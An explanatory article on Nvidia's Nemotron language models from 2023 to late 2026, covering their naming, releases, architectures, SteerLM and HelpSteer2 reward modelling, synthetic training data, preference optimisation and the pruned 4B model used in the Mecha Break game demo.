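# Nvidia's Nemotron models from 2023 to Nemotron 3

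## What the Nemotron models are and how they are named

Nemotron is a family of language models from Nvidia, the American chipmaker whose processors most AI developers use to train and run their systems. The first ones appeared on 15 November 2023, alongside a service on Microsoft's cloud that let companies build their own chatbots, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Nvidia announces generative AI foundry on Azure and new foundational models* (2023). Most Nemotron models read and write text, including code, and some newer ones also accept images, sound and video. The family also includes smaller lines of models that transcribe speech, extract text from scanned documents, search document collections or screen other models' output for harmful content.

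Nvidia lets anyone download most of these models and publishes much of the material behind them. Its developer page defines Nemotron as "a family of open models with open weights, training data, and recipes". Bryan Catanzaro, the company's vice president of applied deep learning research, used the name more broadly on Nvidia's podcast, counting the datasets and training methods as part of Nemotron itself. He is one of three vice presidents leading the work, which has a technical staff of more than 500, according to the Audible listing for his interview with the newsletter Interconnects, *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*.

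In 2023 Nvidia offered the Nemotron models to companies that wanted a customer-service chatbot or an assistant with knowledge of their internal documents. By 2026 it was promoting them for agents, programs in which a model works through a long job in many steps and calls other software as it goes. Nvidia's *LLM Info*, an August 2026 reference sheet written for AI systems to read, gives the intended users as developers of such agents, organisations that must keep their data on their own machines, and AI developers who want a starting point for further training. Its sales argument is mostly about cost. An agent may call a model thousands of times in a few hours, and most of those calls are routine, so the price and speed of an ordinary call matter more than a top score on a hard test.

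### The basic terms

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The numbers inside the model that it uses for this computation are called parameters, and training sets their values. "8B" in a model's name means it has eight billion parameters.

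*Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) shows how the parameters are divided in one early Nemotron model. The model has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Each token has 6,144 parameters for reading it as input and another 6,144 for predicting it as output, for a total of a little over three billion. The other 12.5 billion parameters are in the 32 layers between input and output.

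The stack is a Transformer, the standard design for language models since the late 2010s. Its attention layers let each token draw on all the tokens before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones, which is how a model connects "she" with a name three paragraphs earlier. The layers in between process each token separately.

The memory that attention needs explains much of Nemotron's later history. To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, the software stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token in every attention layer. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text. The dimensions that Parmar and colleagues report imply 65,536 stored numbers per token (32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and 8 of values, 128 numbers to a set), or about 131 kilobytes in 16-bit precision. The model's context length, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, is 4,096,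 so a full cache takes roughly half a gigabyte. At a million tokens, the context length Nvidia now advertises for its main models, the same design would need 131 gigabytes for a single conversation, while the H100 processors on which the team trained the model have 80 gigabytes each. Since 2025 Nvidia has therefore built hybrid models, which replace most of the attention layers with Mamba layers that keep a running summary of fixed size.

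In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token throughout a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. The first Nemotron model was pretrained on 3.8 trillion tokens, according to its catalogue page, Nvidia's *Nemotron-3-8B-Base-4k*. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not yet follow instructions well.

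Post-training teaches a pretrained model to respond well to requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, a program or a second model (called a reward model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The 2023 line-up had a separate download for each stage. Nemotron-3-8B-Base had only pretraining, Chat-SFT added supervised fine-tuning, and Chat-RLHF then added reinforcement learning from human feedback. There were two further versions, one for chatbots with adjustable style and one for question answering.

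"Weights" means roughly the same as "parameters". A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and train it further. Its training data may still be private, and its licence may not allow every use.

Throughput is the number of tokens per second that given hardware generates under a stated workload. It measures speed, and so cost, rather than accuracy, which is the share of test questions a model gets right. Nvidia reports that Nemotron 3 Nano has 3.3 times the throughput of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese model of about the same size, on a single H200 processor with 8,000 input tokens and 16,000 output tokens. A model with higher throughput can still be less accurate, and Nvidia reports accuracy separately. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper for that generation, mentions further speedups on longer texts,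 so the advantage is probably smaller for short questions. For the larger Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia reports up to 7.5 times the throughput of a Qwen model, but that figure is not comparable with Nano's 3.3 because the models and workloads differ, with 64,000 output tokens in Super's test.

### The releases in order

The table lists the main releases. Dates and sizes up to August 2026 come mostly from *LLM Info*. Those for the October models come from Nvidia's announcements of Super VL (Nvidia, 2026) and the smaller Bolt (Nvidia, 2026), and from its *Open From Data Center to Desktop*. A model listed with two sizes is a mixture of experts, whose layers consist of many small networks, only a few of which are used for each token. The first size is the total number of parameters, and the second is the number active for each token.

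| Release | Date | Parameters | Architecture | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3 8B | 15 November 2023 | 8B | Nvidia's own Transformer | Company chatbots, question answering |
| Nemotron-4 15B | February 2024 | 15B | Nvidia's own Transformer | General and multilingual use on one processor |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340B | Nvidia's own Transformer | Writing training data for other models |
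| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | October 2024 | 70B | Meta's Llama | More helpful chat answers |
| Llama Nemotron Nano, Super, Ultra | announced January 2025 | 8B, 49B, 253B | Meta's Llama, partly modified | Reasoning and agents |
| Nemotron-H | 19 March 2025 | 8B and larger | Nvidia's own hybrid | Research on faster models |
| Nemotron Nano 2 | 18 August 2025 | 9B, 12B | Nvidia's own hybrid | Reasoning at low cost |
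| Nemotron 3 Nano | 15 December 2025 | 31.6B / 3.2B | Nvidia's own hybrid | Narrow tasks within a larger agent |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 11 March 2026 | 123.6B / 12B | Nvidia's own hybrid | Groups of agents, high volumes of work |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 28 April 2026 | 33B / 3B | Nvidia's own hybrid | Video, sound, images and text |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June 2026 | 560.5B / 55B | Nvidia's own hybrid | Planning and the hardest reasoning |
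| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | 4.3B | Google's Gemma 3 | Screening text and images |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11 August 2026 | 31.6B / 3B | Nvidia's own hybrid | Fast execution of routine agent steps |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 October 2026 | 120B / 12B | Mixture of experts | Agents that also read documents and images |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B | 15 October 2026 | 74B / 9B | Mixture of experts | Agents on a personal computer |
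| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 23 October 2026 | "E4B" class | Google's Gemma 4 | Voice assistants, game characters, robots |

Nvidia used the Nemotron name before the autumn of 2024, but a common short account of the family leaves out those earlier releases and begins with the Llama-based models. Nvidia's own numbering encourages this. In a company summary quoted by *LLM Info*, "Nemotron 1" means the Llama derivatives, "Nemotron 2" the first hybrids and "Nemotron 3" the current generation.

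Nvidia began with Transformers that it designed and trained from scratch. It released Nemotron-3 8B in November 2023 and the two Nemotron-4 models in the first half of 2024. That year it also made small models out of larger ones by pruning and distillation (cutting parts away and training what remains to imitate the original). In the autumn of 2024 it turned to Meta's open-weight Llama models, which it trained further and partly rebuilt. It returned to its own designs while the Llama line was still growing. Nemotron-H, a research release, came out in March 2025, and Nemotron Nano 2 brought the hybrid design into the regular product line in August 2025, without "Llama" in its name. Nvidia kept publishing compressed versions of the Llama models until November 2025. The main Nemotron 3 models are all hybrids of Nvidia's own design.

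Some Nemotron models are still built on other companies' models. Bolt E4B is Google's Gemma 4 E4B with Nvidia's post-training, Content Safety is adapted from Gemma 3, and several of the reward models are based on Alibaba's Qwen. Nvidia has described the family's origins inconsistently. Its product page described Nemotron models in general as built on top of other "frontier open models", but the company describes Nano 2 as "trained from scratch by NVIDIA".

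Nvidia pretrains Nemotron with Megatron-LM, a library for splitting a large model across many processors that dates from 2019, before any of the Nemotron models. Interconnects begins its Nemotron timeline with that library. NeMo, another name people often confuse with Nemotron, is Nvidia's wider collection of software for preparing data and for training, testing and running models. It also works with other companies' models.

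### Names that look alike

Nemotron-3 8B, from 2023, and Nemotron 3, from two years later, are unrelated generations. Nemotron-3 8B is a small Transformer with a context length of 4,096 tokens, while Nemotron 3 is a line of hybrid models that can take in up to a million. The names are even easier to confuse in downloads, where both contain "nemotron-3". In prose, only the hyphen and the size reliably identify the 2023 model.

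Nvidia is also about to reuse the number four. Nemotron-4 is the pair of Transformers from 2024. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced a Nemotron 4 family with a new architecture, and its first model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. Models named Ultra and Lightning will follow, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the announcement. The same report gives a release date of mid-December 2026, after the Nemotron 4 announcement, for Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an 8B model that sorts requests and decides which ones need a larger model or a person.

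The names "Nano", "Super" and "Ultra" refer to different sizes in different generations. In the Llama-based models of 2025, they meant 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters. In Nemotron 3, they mean 31.6, 123.6 and 560.5 billion, more than twice as many in each case. The older models used all their parameters to process each token, while the Nemotron 3 models use only about 3, 12 and 55 billion. The new Ultra therefore needs more memory than the old one but does less computation per token.

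Within one generation, Nvidia uses the names for roles: Nano for specialised helpers, Lightning for fast routine steps, Super for high volumes of agent work, Ultra for the hardest planning and Bolt for local machines. The names therefore don't strictly follow size. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B is small enough for a laptop, while the larger Nano has 31.6 billion parameters. Lightning has exactly the same total as that larger Nano, 31,577,937,344. The two Bolt models have little in common beyond their role.

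A model's full download name is more informative than its marketing name. In NVIDIA-Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4, "3" is the generation, "120B" is the total number of parameters (rounded down), "A12B" is the number of active parameters, and "NVFP4" is the four-bit format of the stored numbers. An added "Base" marks a model that has had only pretraining. Some names follow a different order, such as Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the name for Nano 2, which has the generation at the end. Other people also convert Nemotron models to new formats and publish them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with "NVIDIA" still in the name. Some of these are "uncensored" versions to which Nvidia's safety claims no longer apply. Only the account name before the slash, "nvidia/", identifies a release as the company's own.

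## Nvidia's first own models, Nemotron-3 8B and Nemotron-4

Nvidia expected companies to use Nemotron-3 8B mainly as a starting point and train it further on their own documents and conversations. Most of its launch post covers installing and customising the model. The design, a GPT-3-style Transformer, was conventional even for November 2023. The instructions, any company documents, the conversation so far and the answer all had to fit within a context length of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words. Nvidia trained the base model for 19 days on 1,024 A100 processors, using text in 53 human languages and 37 programming languages.

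The five versions suited different customers. The base model was for companies that wanted to do all the later training themselves. Nvidia suggested Chat-SFT to companies that wanted to add reinforcement learning based on their own users' preferences. Chat-RLHF was ready to use straight away. Chat-SteerLM let developers change the style of the answers while the model was running. The question-answering version took a passage of text along with each question. Its model card, *Nemotron-3-8B-QA-4k*, gives a standard prompt that includes an instruction to point out when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

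The base model scored an ordinary 54.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 school and professional subjects where guessing would earn 25%. Meta's Llama 2 13B scored 54.8% and the 7B model from the French company Mistral scored 60.1%, according to figures that Parmar and colleagues compiled three months later. Nvidia had also trained the model on the training portions of some academic benchmarks, which probably helped it on similar tests.

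The question-answering version had an F1 score of 41.99% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with no worked examples in the prompt. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, so a correct reply can score badly. If the reference is "1969" and the model answers "on 20 July 1969", only one of its four words matches. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1, so F1 = 2 × (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 40%. Nvidia called the 41.99% state of the art but published no competitor's score alongside it.

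These scores and those of the Nemotron-4 models show how each model compared with others of its time. Newer models perform far better than all of these models.

### RLHF and SteerLM

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with annotators picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from many such choices to score any answer, with higher scores for the kind people picked. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This builds the annotators' preferred mix of brevity, humour and caution into the chat model's parameters.

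Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced the single number with ratings on several named attributes and put those ratings into the prompt. Their training has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the attributes of an answer (quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity and so on) from human ratings.
2. Use that model to label conversations that nobody has rated. The team labelled about 349,000 of them this way.
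3. Fine-tune the chat model on all the conversations, with the labels placed before each answer.
4. Generate new answers with quality set to the maximum, label them, and fine-tune once more on the result.

Step 3 uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss with the attribute values added as an input, −Σ log P(yₜ | x, v, earlier tokens of y), where x is the prompt, v the list of attribute values and y the answer. Bad answers become useful because the model learns them as examples of low quality. At run time, the developer asks for high quality and chooses the other values. This method doesn't need reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate and score new answers throughout training.

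Dong and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking an in-house 43B model "What's a good way to spend a day?" and changing only the humour value in the prompt. With humour set from 0 to 3 on a scale up to 9, the model gave a long list of activities. At 6 it added a tongue-in-cheek reminder about brushing one's teeth and going to bed on time. At 9 it answered, "By spending it with you, of course!" In Nvidia's tutorial for developers, the values range from 0 to 4 and appear in a short line of text such as "quality:4,toxicity:0,humor:0".

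Some attributes respond much better than others. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) turned up verbosity in a SteerLM version of Llama 2, which raised the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up complexity raised the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 American school grades. The toxicity setting was weak too. When Dong and colleagues raised it from the lowest value to the highest, the average score from an automatic toxicity detector rose from 0.063 to 0.104.

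Nvidia also presented SteerLM as better than RLHF, but the evidence for that is thinner. Twelve volunteers ranked answers to 80 prompts, and the results imply that the 43B SteerLM model would beat ChatGPT 3.5 in 59% of comparisons, but the confidence intervals of the two ratings overlap widely. In the HelpSteer experiments, SteerLM scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, and the best RLHF model scored 7.21. However, SteerLM was trained on Nvidia's new ratings, while the RLHF model was trained on an older public set of comparisons. When Wang and colleagues left out the new ratings, SteerLM's score fell to 6.9, so the new data seem to explain its lead better than the method does.

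Outside Nvidia, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compared SteerLM with other methods on dialogue. It found that SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. The test used a reimplementation that differed from Nvidia's in several ways, so the result may not apply to the original. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses a model trained with SteerLM-style labels as a baseline for newer steering methods.

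### Nemotron-4 15B

In February 2024 Nvidia followed the 8B model with Nemotron-4 15B. Parmar and colleagues wanted the best general-purpose model that would fit on a single A100 or H100 processor. With a fixed training budget, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more, and the smaller model costs less to run. Nvidia trained the 15B model on 8 trillion tokens, about 510 per parameter. Chinchilla, the 70B model that started the trend towards more training data in 2022, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

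English made up 70% of the training text, 53 other languages 15%, and code in 43 programming languages the remaining 15%. The team gave the non-English languages extra weight when building the vocabulary, to cover rarer languages better. Training took 13 days, nearly all of it on 2,304 H100s. Afterwards the team trained the model a little further on its better sources and a small number of examples styled like benchmark questions. This improves benchmark scores, and possibly usefulness, but makes the model harder to compare with models that had no such training.

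The results in English, maths and code were mixed, as these figures from Parmar and colleagues show (all in per cent):

| Test | Nemotron-4 15B | Qwen 14B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 34B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBH (varied hard reasoning) | 58.7 | 53.4 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 44.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 64.2 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.0 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 35.4 | 42.2 |
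| HumanEval (Python) | 31.6 | 32.2 | 32.3 | 30.5 | 22.6 |

Nemotron-4 15B beat Llama 2 34B on every test, despite having less than half as many parameters. Google's Gemma 7B, about half Nemotron's size, matched it on three of the four tests, and Alibaba's Qwen was far ahead of it in maths.

Its main strength was in other languages. On questions about short passages in eight languages (TyDiQA), it scored 50.5%, compared with 45.7% for a version of Google's PaLM four times its size. On XCOPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, it averaged 68.9% over 11 languages, compared with 61.4% for the best rival, a specialised multilingual model. But it scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing in Quechua (50.2%), Swahili (52.2%) and Haitian Creole (52.8%). In translation from Chinese, it scored 23.2 on a standard scale, compared with 16.1 for the Chinese model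 Baichuan-2.

Nemotron-4 15B's largest multilingual lead, on school maths problems in ten languages, is also its least certain. It scored 41.3% to PaLM's 32.0%, but its prompts contained worked solutions in English, while PaLM's were in the language of the problem. On TyDiQA, the 15B model barely improved on Nvidia's earlier Nemotron-3 8B. Nvidia reported 49.2% for the 8B model on seven of the test's eight languages, and the 15B model's scores on the same seven average 49.9%. The benchmark material in the older model's training data may partly explain the small difference.

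Nvidia later cut a 4B model out of the 15B one for use in games.

### Nemotron-4 340B and its reward model

Nemotron-4 340B followed in June 2024. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), it has nearly the same design as the 15B model, with 96 layers instead of 32 and the same context length of 4,096 tokens. Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens in the same mix of languages and code. The reported time per training step implies that the first 8 trillion tokens took about 86 days on up to 6,144 H100 GPUs. Nvidia released three versions: a base model, an instruct model that answers requests, and a reward model that grades answers.

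The reward model descends from SteerLM and learned from a new set of human ratings, HelpSteer2. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 American annotators rate two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. They gave every answer a mark from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- Helpfulness: how useful the answer is overall.
- Correctness: whether it includes all the relevant facts and no errors.
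- Coherence: whether it is clear and consistent.
- Complexity: how much expertise somebody would need to write it.
- Verbosity: how much detail it gives, relative to what the prompt asked for.

At least three people rated each answer. At first they agreed poorly on helpfulness, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The team raised this to 0.79 by clarifying the guidelines and discarding about half of the annotations. The kappa for coherence reached only 0.43. The team removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English because the annotators couldn't judge them. Some of the rated answers came from an in-house 43B series that Wang and colleagues call Nemotron-2, which probably explains why Nvidia's public numbering began at three.

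To score an answer, the reward model does the following:

1. It reads the prompt and the complete answer in one pass, without generating any text.
2. At the last token of the answer, the final layer produces 18,432 numbers, which serve as a summary of everything before.
3. An ordinary language model would turn these numbers into probabilities for the next token. The reward model instead has a small output layer that turns them into five numbers, one for each attribute.
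4. Where the user needs a single score, a weighted sum combines the five.

Training reduces the squared difference between these five outputs and the human marks. In their own experiments, which used a smaller reward model built on Llama 3 70B, Wang and colleagues computed the single score as

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

Complexity and verbosity do not count toward this sum, but predicting verbosity helps the model account for length separately. People tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model trained only on their choices can learn to reward length itself. Rating answers one at a time also puts the HelpSteer2 scores on one scale for all prompts, which makes it reasonable to discard everything below a fixed score. A model trained on comparisons learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so its scores are hard to compare across prompts.

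RewardBench, the usual test for reward models at the time, has 2,985 prompts, each with one good and one bad answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the good answer higher. Nemotron-4 340B Reward came first in June 2024 with 92.0%, ahead of a small model trained on GPT-4's judgements, which scored 90.8%. In a post updated that August, Nvidia gave the score as 92.2%. The model's clearest lead was on pairs in which both answers look good, where it scored 87.1% against 80.6% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Several competitors did better on reasoning. Model size accounted for part of the result, since Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% when trained on the same ratings. Rating quality seems to have mattered more, as the same Llama model scored only 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer data. Wang and colleagues chose the weights above because they worked best on RewardBench's own prompts,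 so the results warrant some caution.

### Generating and filtering training data

Nvidia designed the 340B models mainly to generate training data for other models. The instruct model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a program keeps the ones that score well.

Suppose a company wants to train a small science tutor. It asks a model for topics, then for questions on each topic, and one of the questions is "Why does ice float on water?" The instruct model writes three answers. The scores in this table are invented, and the last column uses the weights from Wang and colleagues:

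| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short, explains that ice is less dense | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 6.93 |
| B: the same explanation, but rambling | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 6.18 |
| C: long and fluent, blames trapped air | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.38 |

If the company sets the cut-off at 6, it keeps A and B as examples for supervised fine-tuning and drops C. A filter that selected only for well-written text would have kept C, which scores 3.7 for coherence. The company can also save A and C as a pair for a later stage of training, with A as the preferred answer and C as the rejected one.

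Nvidia used a longer version of this procedure on the 340B instruct model itself. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, generated prompts from 3,000 general topics, 12,000 Python terms and 17,000 mathematics terms. Nvidia mixed in questions from real chatbot users, which were harder than the synthetic ones. For three-turn conversations, one model generated both the user's and the assistant's turns. To make the user's turns more realistic, Nvidia gave the model a personality to adopt as the user and then deleted the thank-yous.

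Nvidia chose between answers with a program when one could check them, as in maths problems with known solutions. For everything else, it first asked a language model to compare the answers, and later switched to the reward model. On the hard RewardBench pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, the reward model picked the right answer 87% of the time and the language model 54%.

Over 98% of the data for aligning the instruct model was synthetic. Nvidia used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half from HelpSteer2. The training stages it describes total about 1.46 million examples, so the share is plausible. Human influence on alignment extended beyond the annotated examples, because the 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs shaped the reward model, which determined much of what went into the rest of the data, and many synthetic answers responded to questions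 from real users. The figure also excludes pretraining, which used ordinary documents.

Nvidia did this work in rounds while pretraining was still under way. It first used Mixtral to generate training data for an early version of the 340B model. The resulting instruct model was better than Mixtral, so Nvidia used it to generate data for a later version, which was better again. Nvidia concluded that a teacher model's quality doesn't limit its student's. That was true here, but the student was a far larger model that was still being pretrained. Nvidia credits the gains to both the better base model and the better data, and the rounds don't show how far a model could improve by training on its own output alone.

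### Training on preferences

After supervised fine-tuning, first on 800,000 coding examples and then on 200,000 mixed ones, Nvidia trained the instruct model on pairs of answers. It started with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without running a reward model during training. For each pair, DPO computes

a = β log [π(good) / π₀(good)] − β log [π(bad) / π₀(bad)],

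where π is the probability that the model gives an answer now, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a constant. The value of a rises as the model shifts towards the good answer and away from the bad one. The loss is −log σ(a), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It keeps falling as a grows, so the training never has enough. Nvidia saw the probabilities of both answers drop over time, even when the good one was excellent, and gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on another.

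DPO also ignores how much better the good answer is. In the ice example it would push as hard to separate A from B, which are both correct, as to separate A from C. Nvidia's remedy was Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which sets a target for each pair. The target b is the difference between the two reward scores, multiplied by a constant that Nvidia set to 1. The loss is

σ(b) log [σ(b) / σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) log [(1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))].

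This is zero when a equals b and grows as a moves away from b in either direction. For A and C, the difference in score is 3.55 and σ(b) is 0.97, so the model should learn to favour A strongly. For A and B, the difference is 0.75 and σ(b) is 0.68. Once the model favours A by that much, favouring it more would raise the loss, so B stays fairly probable, as a decent answer should.

Nvidia ran DPO once, on 160,000 pairs, and RPO three times, on 300,000. The first round of RPO brought the biggest change. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing a fixed number of paragraphs, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 61.7% to 78.2%. Part of this gain came from training on similar prompts, since Nvidia had built some of them from the instruction templates published with IFEval. The MT-Bench score rose from 7.90 to 8.21 in the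 same round. Nvidia describes the RPO gains as uniform, which is true of the three rounds taken together, but the MT-Bench score fell slightly in the last round and the Python score in the second.

### What the 340B model was good for

The finished instruct model was strong for an open-weight model in June 2024 without being clearly the best. Nvidia compared it with these models, among others:

| Test | Nemotron-4 340B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2 72B | GPT-4 (November 2023) |
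| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.22 | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.79 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 41.5 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| IFEval, whole prompts (%) | 79.9 | 77.8 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| HumanEval (%) | 73.2 | 81.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

On MT-Bench it scored about the same as Llama 3, which has roughly a fifth as many parameters, but it was well behind Llama 3 in Python. On AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge answers to simple requests and corrects for their length, it was clearly ahead of Llama 3 but behind GPT-4.

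Human judges rated it closer to GPT-4. Nvidia's annotators compared the two on 136 prompts and preferred Nemotron in 28.2% of cases and GPT-4 in 25.2%, with ties in the rest. These percentages are consistent with 115 wins and 103 losses in 408 judgements, three for each prompt, and a margin of 12 could easily be chance. Because the annotators worked for Nvidia's study and the prompts were few, the comparison shows at most that Nemotron was about as good as GPT-4 for ordinary requests.

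Running the model was expensive. Nvidia chose its size so that the parameters, which take up 341 gigabytes in an eight-bit format, would fit on one DGX H100, a server with eight processors and 640 gigabytes of memory. In 16-bit precision they take up 682 gigabytes, which is too much for that server. Llama 3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit precision and a fifth as much computation per token. A company that wanted a model to answer customers would find it hard to justify Nemotron's cost for such a small gain in quality.

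When a company uses a model to write training data, nobody is waiting for the answers, and the company pays to generate each one only once. A small model trained on those answers is then cheap to run for as long as it stays in use. Licence terms also mattered, because OpenAI forbade customers to use GPT-4's output to build competing models, while Nvidia allowed this with its own model's output.

Wang and colleagues tested this use with Daring Anteater, a dataset of 100,000 conversations, about 93% of them synthetic. Mixtral and an earlier version of the 340B model generated the synthetic part. Fine-tuning the Llama 3 70B base model on these conversations gave an MT-Bench score of 7.96, against 6.75 with an older dataset written by volunteers. Further training with the Llama-based reward model raised the best score to 8.28, achieved with a revised SteerLM, compared with 8.16 for Meta's Llama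 3 70B Instruct. DPO gave the best results on factual questions and hard prompts, and reinforcement learning gave the AlpacaEval score closest to that of Meta's model. On each benchmark, at least one of Nvidia's versions matched Meta's model, but none matched it on every benchmark.

Nvidia's blog post says the case study matched Meta's model with "only 1% of the human-annotated data". Wang and colleagues instead compare all of their roughly 110,000 examples, most of them synthetic, with the 10 million examples that Meta reported. Counting examples also leaves out the resources used to train the 340B model that wrote many of them. The study is decent evidence that a small set of well-made synthetic conversations can replace a very large collection. It provides less evidence about the 340B reward model, because the experiments used the Llama-based one.

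The 340B model also made mistakes when Nvidia's testers asked it leading questions. It answered that certain prime numbers were not prime and gave confident yes-or-no answers to logic problems that have no solution. A model trained on such answers would learn the mistakes unless a filter caught them, and a reward model used as a filter could miss some because it only imitates human raters.

HelpSteer2 has stayed in use longer than the models it helped to train. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) used its five attributes to test whether a model can adapt to different people's preferences. Nvidia also trained its next reward model on HelpSteer2, this time starting from Llama 3.1 70B. Nvidia reported that this model scored 94.1% on RewardBench in the autumn of 2024. Since it was also a fifth of the size, there was little reason left to run the 340B version.

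## The small model in the Mecha Break demo

At the Gamescom trade fair in August 2024, Nvidia showed a version of Mecha Break, a multiplayer game about piloting giant robots (mechs), in which the player could talk to a mechanic before battle. The mechanic explained the mission, helped the player choose a mech and changed its paintwork on request. TweakTown's *AI-powered NVIDIA ACE Digital Human added to this multiplayer PC game* gives the mechanic's name as Martel. Nemotron-Mini 4B Instruct, a cut-down version of Nemotron-4 15B, generated the mechanic's lines on the player's own graphics card.

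The demo advertised ACE (Avatar Cloud Engine), Nvidia's collection of software for game characters that can listen, talk and move their faces. Nvidia had introduced ACE in 2023 with a short ramen shop scene built for the purpose. Mecha Break, from the studio Amazing Seasun Games, was the first game to show it. Developers can swap other companies' models into ACE, and two of the four models in this demo were not Nvidia's.

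### From the player's request to the mechanic's answer

In the demo video the player asks about repainting the mech, as Loynds, in *Nvidia's talking NPCs are coming to speedrun menus for you*, describes. Nnoli, in *SLMming Down Latency*, gives the order in which ACE's parts handle a spoken request. For the paint job it would go roughly like this:

1. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, turns the player's words into text on the PC.
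2. The game puts this text into a prompt, along with a description of the mechanic, some facts about the game and a list of functions that the model may call. The Nemotron model reads the prompt on the graphics card.
3. The model writes a function call that contains the chosen colour. The game repaints the mech and reports the result to the model, which then writes the mechanic's reply.
4. The PC sends the reply to ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, and its servers send back speech.
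5. Audio2Face, an Nvidia model on the PC, works out the movements of the mouth, eyes and head from the speech, and the game draws the mechanic.

The details of steps 2 and 3 come from the prompt format on Nvidia's catalogue page, *Nemotron-Mini-4B-Instruct*, and the studio may have arranged them a little differently. Step 4 required an internet connection, even though Nvidia promoted the demo as AI that runs on the player's machine. The delays from the steps add up, and Nnoli's main argument for using a small model here is that it starts its answer sooner than a large one.

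Nvidia trained the model in three skills that such a character needs. One is role-play, which keeps the mechanic in character. Nvidia trained this skill on about 10,000 turns of dialogue with game characters and tested it on about 1,000 more, but the catalogue page doesn't list a score.

The second skill, retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from text that a search program has found and added to the prompt. Mecha Break wasn't out yet, so the model could hardly have learned about its mechs in pretraining, and a studio can update a database of mechs much more easily than it can retrain a model. Nvidia's sample program leaves little room for the added text, because it sets aside only 512 of the 4,096 tokens the model can handle for the whole exchange.

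The model also had to learn function calling, which means writing commands the game can execute. Without it, the mechanic could talk about a new coat of paint but couldn't apply one.

### Cutting 15 billion parameters to 4 billion

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) describes how Nvidia made the small model. Nvidia removed the parts of the trained 15B model that contributed least (pruning), then trained the remainder to reproduce the original's output (distillation). It called the resulting models Minitron.

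One way to prune a Transformer is to remove whole layers. The other is to make every layer narrower by removing attention heads (the units in an attention layer that each detect different connections between tokens), neurons (the units in the layers that process each token separately) or channels (the positions in the list of numbers that represents a token).

The team ran 1,024 text samples through the model and recorded each part's activations, the numbers it produced, to find out which parts mattered. A head's importance is the length of its output vector, √(x₁² + x₂² + …), and a neuron's or channel's is the size of its value. The team averaged these scores over the tokens in each sample, then combined them across samples. Parts whose output stays close to zero can be removed. This method only requires running the model forwards, which takes much less compute than calculating how the loss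 would change with each parameter.

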